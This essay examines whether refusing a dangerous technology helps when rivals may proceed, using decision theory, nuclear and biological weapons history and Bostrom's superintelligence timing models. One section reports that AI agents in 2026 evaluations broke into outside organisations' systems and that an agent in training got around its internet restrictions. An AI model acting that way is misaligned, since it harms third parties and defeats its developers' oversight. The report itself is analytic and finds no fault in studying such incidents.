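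An experiment suggests that people behave somewhat as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but built up a personal risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Attitudes to risk did not fully explain who chose it, since early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also mattered. Participants risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people would behave with everyone's lives at stake, but fear of falling behind is unlikely to be weaker in a real race.

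### When rivals reason alike

Decision theorists disagree about whether a developer should treat its own choice as a guide to the choice of another developer that reasons in much the same way. The prisoner's dilemma described earlier shows why. In that game, a developer counts both pausing as 2, both proceeding as 10, pausing alone as 12 and proceeding alone as 0.

Under causal decision theory, people should consider only what their choice would cause. One developer's secret decision can't affect the other's, so *p* is the same whether it pauses or proceeds. Pausing loses 2 + 10*p* points and proceeding loses 10*p*, so proceeding is always better by two points, even if the rival is an exact copy.

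Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen. If the developers are alike, one's decision to pause is evidence that the other will pause too. Suppose the rival has an 80 percent chance of proceeding if I proceed, but only 50 percent if I pause. Pausing then has an expected loss of 7 and proceeding a loss of 8, so I should pause. In general, pausing is better if the rival's chance of proceeding is more than 20 percentage points higher if I proceed than if I pause.

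Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, an actor should choose as though it were settling the result of its reasoning wherever that reasoning takes place. A rival that reasons in exactly the same way will reach the same result, so the only real options are 2 and 10. If the rival only might reason the same way, and its choice is otherwise unrelated to the actor's, pausing is better when the chance that it does is above one in five.

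The last two theories can disagree about which similarities between the developers matter. Suppose an investment boom is pushing both developers to proceed. If one pauses, this suggests that the pressure is weaker than it seemed, so the other may pause too. An evidential decision theorist would treat this as a reason to pause, but a functional decision theorist would not, because the developers share a source of pressure and not a way of reasoning.

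A threshold of 20 percent is probably harder to meet than it sounds. Two chief executives who both use the replacement argument may still have different information, investors and opinions of each other. The thought that similar reasoners will choose alike must also lead the rival to pause, and a rival who follows causal decision theory would ignore it. Developers also know a good deal about their own inclinations before they decide, so they may learn little new about anyone else from their final choice. And a company's decision usually depends on its board and investors as well as on one person's reasoning.

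Relying heavily on a correlation between rivals' choices would therefore be unwise. But under any of the three theories, an actor that finds the replacement argument convincing has learned that similar rivals may find it convincing too, and might stop if they had reason to think the actor would.

### Predicting one's own bad behaviour

Actors who use the replacement argument treat a rival's predicted wrongdoing as fixed. Philosophers have asked whether people may treat their own future conduct the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives the standard example. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before an important job talk. It would be best if she agreed and wrote the comments. If she declines, the student will ask someone less helpful and get a worse job, but if she agrees and never writes them, the student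 will get no job. She can write the comments, but if she agrees, she won't.

Possibilists say she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do, while actualists say she should decline, because of what would actually happen if she agreed.

A developer that plans to enter a race and stop at a danger line is in a similar position. Suppose the total risk is 5 percent if the developer stays out, 3 percent if it enters and stops at the line, and 6 percent if it enters and fails to stop. If competition would in fact keep it from stopping, a possibilist would tell it to enter and an actualist to stay out.

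One objection to possibilism is that following its advice can lead to the worst outcome. A friend of Procrastinate's would surely tell her to decline. Possibilists can reply that she has an unconditional duty to agree and write the comments, and a conditional duty to decline if she isn't going to write them. The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people too easily, since Procrastinate escapes a duty by being unreliable. Similarly, a government might claim that it has to build a weapon now because it would otherwise give in to pressure and build a worse one later.

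Actualism seems the safer guide for decisions about extinction, because the people at risk are affected by what the developer does, not by what it could have done. But the developer may be able to change what it would do by giving an outside body the power to stop it. It could then enter the race knowing that it would stop, and both theories would favour entering.

Neither actualism nor possibilism allows a developer to ignore its rivals' likely behaviour. Woodard points out in *What's wrong with possibilism* that possibilists treat only the agent's own later acts as open and, like actualists, take other people's responses as given.

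Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, also argues that someone can have a reason to play their part in a good joint action even if the others are unwilling to play theirs. Discussing Williams's story about Jim and the villagers, Woodard suggests that Jim's reasons may depend on what Pedro could do as well as on what he would do. Pedro could refuse to shoot. If he and Jim both refused, they would together have done nothing wrong, and this may be why Jim has some reason to refuse even though Pedro will then kill all twenty villagers.

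That plausibly explains why Jim would feel reluctant. But a reason to play one's part can be outweighed, and it would need to be very strong to justify leaving the risk at 12 percent when proceeding would have reduced it to 10.

### Promises that depend on what others do

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back if named others do too. Parfit listed a joint conditional agreement among the solutions to prisoner's dilemmas, but thought people could rarely achieve one. He was thinking largely of dilemmas involving large numbers of people, whereas a dangerous technology may have only a few developers.

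Such a promise answers the replacement argument in two ways. First, an actor that makes one does not give up its position to a rival that proceeds, because the promise then lapses. Second, the promise changes the rival's options. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival was tempted to proceed because it hoped to be the only one with the technology. If it knows that the first developer will respond by proceeding too, it must choose between a payoff of 2 if both proceed and 10 if both pause, so it should pause. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this, since a promise that the rival hears and believes affects what the rival does.

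The rival has to believe the threat as well as the promise. In these games the threat is credible because the first developer would rather join the race than stay out. But a developer that cared only about lowering the risk would not carry out the threat if two developers were much more dangerous than one.

Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting. If two developers each promise to pause if the other does, neither breaks its promise if both proceed. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' safeguards if there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risk. This promise has the same weakness, because if every developer made it, none would have to go first. The developers could avoid this by setting a date on which all of them will stop, or one could pause briefly and extend the pause only if the others joined, as some scientists have done when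 proposing a moratorium.

Each side then needs to know whether the other is keeping its promise. Let *d* be the chance of catching a cheat in time to respond. A developer that cheats in the prisoner's dilemma has an expected loss of 10*d*, because it faces an open race (a loss of 10) if caught and wins alone (no loss) if not. Keeping the promise means a loss of 2, so cheating is the worse choice if *d* is above 20 percent. An honest developer also has to consider the chance that the other will cheat without being caught. Keeping the promise is still better than an open race as long as that chance is below 80 percent.

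Those standards are low only because the invented figures make a joint pause much safer than a race. The checks have to be better when the two sides have less to gain from an agreement. If pausing together left a risk of 8 percent instead of 2, for example, inspectors would have to catch more than 80 percent of cheats in time, and an honest developer could tolerate less than a 50 percent chance of undetected cheating.

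Inspectors also have to find a secret project well before it succeeds, so how quickly they must work depends on how fast a cheat could finish. If a false alarm leads a developer to accuse its rival, the accusation may start the race that both were trying to avoid. Even perfect inspection would not cover developers that never signed on to the promise.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues also implies that if inspection reveals how capable each side is, a leader may discover that a rival is close behind and start cutting corners. Yet Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. Inspectors could perhaps report only whether each side was keeping its promise, not how close it was to success. That would be easier if the promise concerned something they could measure from outside, such as computing power in use, than if each side promised not to build anything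 dangerous.

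## What happened when states and scientists held back

A conditional promise is worth making only if rivals might hold back too, and people who use the replacement argument usually doubt that they would. Past cases in which a state or a scientist refused a dangerous step offer a limited test of that doubt. Whether someone else took the step is a separate question from whether the refusal changed what anyone else did, because a rival that has already made up its mind will go ahead whoever refuses.

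### The German bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction by 1934. Forge's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* describes how Szilard spent the years from 1935 to 1942 pressing for research into whether it could power a bomb. He disliked weapons, but he knew how good German physicists were and feared what the Nazis intended for the Jews. After two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938, he expected Germany to work out how to build a bomb. He thought an Allied bomb might deter Hitler from using his.

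Fear of a German bomb was at its worst in 1942. That June, Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had seen no intelligence about German work, and assumed that German physicists had understood the same things as his own colleagues, which they largely had. But at about the same time, the German authorities decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare during the war, and carried on with a modest research programme on reactors. They also thought the Americans were extremely unlikely to succeed.

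So each side misjudged the other. The Americans built the bomb because they feared a German one, which never came. German restraint was not the reason the Allies built it, since they spent the next two years trying to find out whether the Germans had held back.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Groves agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but would not consider the question settled while any real possibility remained. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February that the Americans were probably in a race, and in June that they had been in one. In November Samuel Goudsmit, who led a team of investigators following the Allied armies into Europe, concluded from captured papers and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves doesn't seem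 to have been fully convinced until the following spring.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined so that the Allies could deter Hitler, according to Digital Commonwealth's record of an interview with him. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then dying in their thousands fighting Germany. Late that year, when it became clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, the only scientist to leave the laboratory for that reason.

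Rotblat later tried to explain why others who had joined for the same reason stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and these scientists thought debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it.

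Rotblat was writing forty years later about other people's motives, so this is only one man's impression. Still, he did not include the replacement argument among their reasons, though it had brought some of these scientists to Los Alamos.

The project went on without Rotblat, and there is no sign that his departure changed anybody's mind. It hardly could have, because he wasn't allowed to tell anybody the real reason for it. Security officers had compiled a file that made him out to be a Soviet spy. Their chief conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat keep his reason secret, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. Glover thought that a refusal on principle could encourage other people to refuse, but it can only do that if they know about it.

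Szilard stayed on the project, and in June 1945 he and several colleagues urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited island. The government ignored them. Forge suggests that scientists should work on weapons only under an immediate threat, and should keep the patents so that they can withdraw a design once the threat has passed. He admits this may be utopian. Szilard had patented the chain reaction and signed the patent over to the Royal Navy to keep it from the Germans, but the patent gave him no say over the bombing of Hiroshima.

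### The hydrogen bomb

Before building the hydrogen bomb, the Americans argued about what would happen if they refused to build it. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb, like those dropped on Japan, to ignite fusion in a cheap fuel such as deuterium. Because designers can keep adding fuel, only the difficulty of delivering the bomb limits the size of the explosion. According to Galison and Bernstein (1989), Edward Teller told Enrico Fermi in 1945 that people could delay such a weapon but not prevent it. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Teller and his allies called for a crash programme.

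The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers what to do about the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build it, although the committee thought such an effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. Six of the eight members present wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the bomb. These six weren't sure that the Soviet Union could build one within a decade. They argued that if it did, American work on the bomb would not have deterred it, and the existing stock of atomic bombs could answer an attack about as well as a hydrogen bomb could.

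Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two, wanted to link the American refusal to an international pledge. They wanted the president to say that it was wrong to begin such a programme and to invite other countries to promise not to begin one. They thought the pledge would be useful even without inspectors, because a country close to having the weapon would need to test it, and others would very probably detect the preparations or the test.

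Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, disagreed with both groups. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Atomic Archive), he replied that all war is horrible and that the president should not renounce the weapon until somebody found a way to abolish war. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), issued on 31 January, Truman announced that work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

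The New York Review of Books points out that neither the American government nor Stalin's held back or raised the question of restraint with the other. George Kennan, a senior State Department adviser on the decision, didn't know how many atomic bombs the United States had, although the committee's case for refusing depended on the country having plenty.

We can therefore only guess what a refusal would have led to. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which designed hydrogen bombs, made the most careful attempt to work it out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). He granted that the Soviet Union would probably have gone ahead whatever the Americans did, and asked how much that would have mattered.

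| | First American hydrogen bomb test | First comparable Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst plausible case, the Soviet scientists work exactly as fast as they really did. In August 1953 they test a bomb of a few hundred kilotons that gets part of its energy from fusion, and the Americans detect it. The Soviet bomb gives no great advantage, because the Americans already have a 500-kiloton fission bomb, which they really did test in 1952. But it prompts an American crash programme. If that programme takes as long as the real one, it succeeds in April 1956. York thought that better computers and several more years of background research might have brought the date forward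 to September 1955. The two countries would then have developed the hydrogen bomb within a few months of each other, and the Americans would still have had far more fission bombs and more capacity to turn a prototype into an arsenal.

Soviet scientists had learned from the American test of November 1952 that a much more powerful design existed. York thought it more likely that, without that knowledge, they would have needed several more years.

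On these estimates, the United States would have lost its three-year lead by refusing, or lost nothing if the Soviet programme had slowed down as York expected. Refusing would also have delayed the first hydrogen bomb by about three years. York thought a long enough delay might have left the decision to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than their predecessors. He put the odds of an agreement well below even, but thought one would have been so valuable that the chance was worth a small risk.

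In his reply to the replacement argument, York granted that *q* could be close to 1 but argued that the Americans could safely come second, because they could wait for signs of a Soviet bomb and then respond. That is a good answer when the danger is that only an enemy has the weapon. It would not have answered the fear that the first bomb might ignite the atmosphere, because if it had, nobody would have been left to respond.

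American officials at the time thought the United States could not risk coming second. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of Defense (Foster)* asked for a review of the thermonuclear effort and warned that a Russian lead "would be disastrous". The race was less close than many people later believed. They thought it had been very close because the Soviet test of August 1953 came only ten months after the first American one. According to *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), the Soviet device of 1953 was a large fission bomb boosted by fusion, and the Soviet Union did not test a design comparable to the American one until three years after the American test.

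### Would Stalin have stopped?

Andrei Sakharov, who designed the Soviet bombs and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, thought Teller had been right to push for the hydrogen bomb. In a 1989 text quoted in *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020), he wrote that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet nuclear project, already knew what the weapon could do and would never have given it up. They would have seen American restraint as a trick or as "a manifestation of stupidity or weakness", and exploited it. Sakharov also dismissed Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge.

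Documents released since 1995 support him. The Soviet crash programme began in June 1948, nineteen months before Truman's decision, whereas York had believed that both countries started high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. But according to Gorelik, Stalin stepped up the work because of a report two months earlier from Klaus Fuchs, a spy who had worked at Los Alamos and passed on American ideas for the bomb. Teller's research had helped to start the Soviet programme before the US government decided to build the weapon.

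Sakharov and York disagree less than they seem to. Sakharov said that the Soviet leaders would not have stopped, and York's estimates assume the same. They disagree over whether the Soviets would have gained much by continuing. Sakharov knew the Soviet system from the inside, but he was describing Stalin and Beria. Stalin died in March 1953 and his successors arrested Beria three months later, more than two years before the Soviet Union tested a true hydrogen bomb. York's best case depended on Khrushchev, so Sakharov's remarks don't rule it out.

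Hans Bethe warned in 1952 that if the Americans publicly intensified their efforts, they would "force the Russians even more into developing this weapon". Some evidence supports him. In the months after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government moved Sakharov to its main weapons laboratory and ordered production of the special fuels that his design needed. This doesn't prove much, because the Soviet programme was already growing.

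The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that fallout from the American tests also gave other countries information they needed to copy the design. Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, a leading government scientist, had tried to delay the 1952 test, and Oppenheimer later explained that they thought the Soviets would learn a lot from the debris. Soviet scientists have since said that they bungled the analysis, though they almost certainly detected the ten-megaton explosion itself.

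How long they would have taken without that clue depends on how hard the central idea was to find. In 1951 Teller, working with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, saw how to use radiation from a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel before igniting it. Bethe called this discovery "largely accidental" and doubted that anyone else in the United States could have made it. Teller called it a fairly small change to ideas from 1946, and said Los Alamos could have had the hydrogen bomb in 1947 if its best people had tried.

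If Bethe was right, an American refusal might have delayed the hydrogen bomb everywhere for many years, but York was then too confident that the Americans could have caught up on schedule. If Teller was right, the Soviets would not have been delayed for long, and neither would the Americans once they started. Sakharov made the same discovery about three years after Teller, which suggests that it did not require unique genius, although he already knew that the Americans had exploded something enormous. Gorelik thinks Sakharov might have made the discovery sooner if Beria had not refused, in March 1949, to let his group see Fuchs's reports.

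### Biologists and biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for other countries to do the same. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned them for all its members but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

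This is weaker support for the replacement argument than it looks, because the Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since the 1920s, long before the Americans stopped. But the American refusal doesn't seem to have restrained it either. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who emigrated to the United States, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still working in secret. Sakharov said Stalin would have reacted to a renunciation of the hydrogen bomb in much the same way.

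Nixon was not necessarily wrong to give up biological weapons. His advisers thought that they were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons, and that poorer countries might learn how to make them from American research. An American stock of anthrax would not have prevented the accident at Sverdlovsk.

Biologists have restrained themselves more successfully. In the early 1970s Paul Berg was preparing to put DNA from a monkey virus possibly linked to cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard about the experiment and helped persuade him to halt it. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the moratorium until the following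 February, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules.

In this case nobody else took the risk, and one group's refusal changed what others did. But the moratorium covered only a few kinds of experiment in a small field whose members mostly knew each other, and they expected it to end within months. Each laboratory lost about as much time as its competitors. A ban of ten years, or one that gave a defector a large military advantage, would have been a much harder test of restraint.

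In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves. The group said nobody should make mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe.

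Researchers have continued to discuss the proposal at international meetings, but they can't yet know how well it will work. The scientists who made the proposal thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody has had to give up something within reach. The best time to agree may be this early, before any laboratory or company depends on the work.

### The AI pauses of 2026

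OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026 after their own systems had escaped control. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during evaluations, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

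In September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October.

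Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, posted that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

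Other developers carried on. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model in August, and Google announced a new flagship at the end of September. But companies prepare such releases for months, so the dates don't show that anybody sped up because OpenAI had stopped. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest run.

OpenAI and Anthropic were also trying to regain control of systems that had got into other people's computers, which is a reason to stop regardless of what competitors do. Altman's promise is better evidence that one company's restraint can influence another, though letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

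### Technologies that nobody builds

These cases all became famous because people argued about them, but Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, has looked for less obvious ones. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she disputed that people always build whatever is valuable. Her examples include human cloning, new recreational drugs, geoengineering, and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. American regulators also stopped human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus for about thirty years, although the bacterium kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. AI Impacts has since collected cases in which people resisted a technology despite strong incentives to pursue it.

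Grace's list shows that profit and usefulness are not always enough to get a technology developed. It is weaker evidence about what determined rivals would do. Some of the technologies would benefit the public without making their developers much money, and few would let one country dominate another. Regulation also explains much of the restraint, and a national regulator has no authority over foreign governments.

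The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture seems to support the opposite conclusion. Bostrom proposes that unless scientific and technological progress effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could give them. If he is right, refusing to develop a technology can only delay it, as Teller told Fermi about the hydrogen bomb.

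The conjecture sets no date, however, and *q* means little without one. Suppose that after a refusal there is a 5 percent chance each year that somebody else takes the step. The chance that someone has done so is then

1 − 0.95^*T*

after *T* years. That comes to 40 percent after ten years, 92 percent after fifty and more than 99 percent after a hundred. A person who says that replacement is almost certain and one who says that it is unlikely may therefore agree about everything except how far ahead to look. It is also easy to support a claim about the next five years with an argument that applies only to the very long run.

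### Why the cases give only a rough rate

The value of *q* these cases suggest depends on how they are counted. There are five to count: the German authorities in 1942, Rotblat, Nixon, the DNA researchers, and the AI companies in 2026. This leaves out the hydrogen bomb, which nobody refused, and mirror life, where it is too early to say. In all but the DNA case, other people did the dangerous work, which suggests a *q* of 80 percent. But those people were already doing it, and none of the four cases shows that anyone began, or went faster, because somebody else had stopped. If only that kind of replacement counts, the rate is zero out of five. The higher count isn't simply wrong, though, because a rival that would have gone ahead in any case is still someone else taking the risk.

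Five cases are too few to settle the question, and they are not a random sample. Historians often write about weapons that states competed to build, but rarely about projects that one group dropped and nobody else took up. This makes replacement look more common than it is. Secrecy makes it look less common. Anyone making the same count in 1975 would have listed biological weapons as a success, because both superpowers had just joined a treaty against them and few people outside the Soviet Union knew about Biopreparat.

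The motives are also hard to compare. Germany gave up on building an atomic bomb because of its cost, Nixon gave up weapons that he didn't think he needed, and OpenAI stopped partly because its agents were attacking other people's computers. Cases in which an actor lost little by holding back are weak evidence of what happens when an actor has to give up something that it and its rivals badly want.

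Finally, if restraint is judged only by whether the technology was eventually built, every delay counts as a failure. If York's estimates are right, both superpowers would have had the hydrogen bomb by 1958 even if the United States had refused to build it, but the world would have had three extra years without the weapon. The value of those years would have depended on what people did with them.

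## Whether the same risk is smaller when taken later

Anyone who says that somebody will eventually take a risk, as Teller said of the hydrogen bomb, admits that restraint can delay it. Whether a delay like the three years York estimated is worth having depends on how the danger changes in the meantime.

### Risks run once and risks run every year

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes step risks from state risks. People face a step risk once, when they go through a transition. The first atomic test carried a risk of this kind, because if it could have ignited the air, it would have done so whether it took place in 1945 or 1965. People face a state risk for as long as they stay in some condition. Two countries that keep nuclear missiles aimed at each other risk war every year, so doing this for twenty years is roughly twice as dangerous as doing it for ten.

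Delay reduces a step risk only if people use the time to make the step safer or to learn more about it. Delaying the first atomic bomb test would not have changed whether the explosion could ignite nitrogen in the atmosphere, but it could have given physicists longer to check their calculations. That would have helped if whoever ended up in charge of the test was prepared to cancel it if the calculations showed a danger.

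A step can also begin a state risk, as the hydrogen bomb did, or end one, as a technology that could stop engineered pandemics might. Delaying a step that would end a risk leaves people exposed to it for longer. People who oppose delay usually hope the step will protect them from something. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that the strongest argument for hurrying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is that it could counter the dangers of other new technologies, such as synthetic biology and autonomous weapons.

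### What a delay is worth

Suppose that a step carries a 10 percent risk of extinction today, and that safety research cuts this by a tenth each year, to 9 percent after one year and 8.1 percent after two. Suppose also that the background risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe from other sources while people put off the step, is 0.1 percent, and that a successful step would end it. If people wait *t* years, the total risk is

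1 − 0.999^*t* × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9^*t*)

Here 0.999^*t* is the chance of surviving the wait, and the part in brackets is the chance of surviving the step. The last column of the table shows the total if a careless rival takes the step instead, with a risk that starts at 15 percent and falls at the same rate.

| Years of waiting | Risk of the step | Background risk so far | Total risk | Total risk with the careless rival |
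|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| 1 | 9% | 0.1% | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 0.3% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 0.5% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

Waiting three years lowers the total risk from 10 percent to about 7.6 percent, which prevents about 195 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. So if the replacement is as careful as the first actor but needs three more years, refusing is well worth it even though someone else is certain to take the step.

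Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the step's risk by more than the background risk adds. In the first year, the step's risk falls by one percentage point, so waiting is worthwhile unless the background risk is above about 1.1 percent a year. The yearly reduction shrinks as the step becomes safer. After about 22 years, it no longer makes up for a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, and further waiting increases the total risk.

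The answer changes if the rival is careless. If the first actor refuses and the rival takes the step three years later, the total risk is about 11.2 percent, compared with 10 percent if the first actor goes ahead at once. The risk is higher because three years of safety research do not make up for the rival's carelessness. The rival would have to take a little over four years for refusal to lower the risk.

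Even a delay too short to justify refusing makes the case for going ahead harder to prove. Under the formula for one actor and one replacement, if there is no delay, going ahead lowers the risk when the replacement probability *q* is above 67 percent. If the rival needs three years, *q* has to be above about 89 percent, leaving aside what happens after the third year. An actor who estimates *q* at 80 percent and forgets about the delay would therefore make the wrong decision.

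These figures assume that safety research continues during the wait and that the rival uses the results. If the rival ignores those results, its risk stays at 15 percent and waiting gains nothing. Progress may also be slow if, as Anthropic has argued, some problems appear only in very capable systems. Nobody has measured how fast the risk from AI falls with time, so the fall of a tenth a year used here is only an illustration.

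### Bostrom's case against a long wait

The calculation so far leaves out people who die of ordinary causes during the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 186 million in three years, which is nearly as many as the expected deaths the three-year delay prevented. If the step would have cured ageing and disease, these deaths also count against waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses this point to argue that people now alive would probably live longer if developers built superintelligence fairly soon, even at a considerable risk of extinction.

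He takes a person-affecting perspective, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. From that perspective, he thinks, building superintelligence is more like having a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for life, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

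(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit drops to 33 percent.

A second model lets people choose when to launch. Each person has a yearly chance of dying of 1 in 40 before the launch and 1 in 1,400 after a successful one, while safety research reduces the risk of the launch at a steady rate *r*. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some of the people who would have benefited die first. The two effects balance when the risk of launching has fallen to

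(1/40 − 1/1,400) / (1/40 + *r*)

If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch should go ahead once the risk is below 18.6 percent. A launch that carries a 10 percent risk today should therefore happen immediately, one that carries a 20 percent risk should wait eight months, and one that carries a 50 percent risk should wait a little over nine years.

The best delay is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and also when it is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. If there is no progress at all, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, even if the risk is 95 percent.

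Bostrom then adds three complications. Giving less weight to years in the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, and people's reluctance to gamble the years they already expect to have lengthens it slightly. Assuming that life would be better after the launch shortens it. With all three included, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best delay is 8.4 years, which leaves a risk of 20.6 percent at launch.

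His most realistic model assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In his main scenarios, the risk falls by about 30 percent in the first three and a half months and by another quarter over the following year, and then progress slows. The best time to pause is therefore after building the system but before using it widely, and the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

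One of the assumptions exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. A yearly death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, gives the right average of 40 more years of life, but most deaths happen in old age. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population each year. With that rate in his formula, the acceptable risk falls from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent, and a launch with a 10 percent risk should wait roughly four years instead of going ahead at once. That is still much shorter than the 22-year wait that minimised the total risk of extinction.

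### What the models leave out

None of Bostrom's models includes a rival. In each, a single decision-maker chooses the launch date, so the models can't show whether refusing to launch would delay the launch or only change who carries it out.

Bostrom does discuss rivals in prose. He finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current leader is only a few months ahead, and the best pause in his scenarios is often longer. For example, if the system is five years away and the risk today is 50 percent, he finds that the best pause after building it is 1.3 years. A developer with a four-month lead would have to persuade its competitors to stop as well, or launch with more risk than is optimal in the model.

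He also lists ways a badly designed pause could do harm. A pause that comes too early may convince people that pausing is pointless. One that exempts national security may move the work into military programmes, and one that covers only some countries may leave it to less scrupulous developers. An international ban gives its members a reason to cheat and to accuse each other of cheating, but enforcing it strictly could require a dangerously powerful authority. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

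Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these possibilities is. They count against particular pauses more than against delay in general, and he doesn't claim that his analysis supports any specific policy.

### How the answer changes when future generations count

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, found it shocking that Bostrom had left out future generations, since Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that those generations matter enormously. Häggström also thought the paper gave too little weight to what living people want. He doubted that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for the chance to live to 1,000. He thought the builders of superintelligence should have the consent of at least a solid majority of people, though not necessarily of everyone on Earth.

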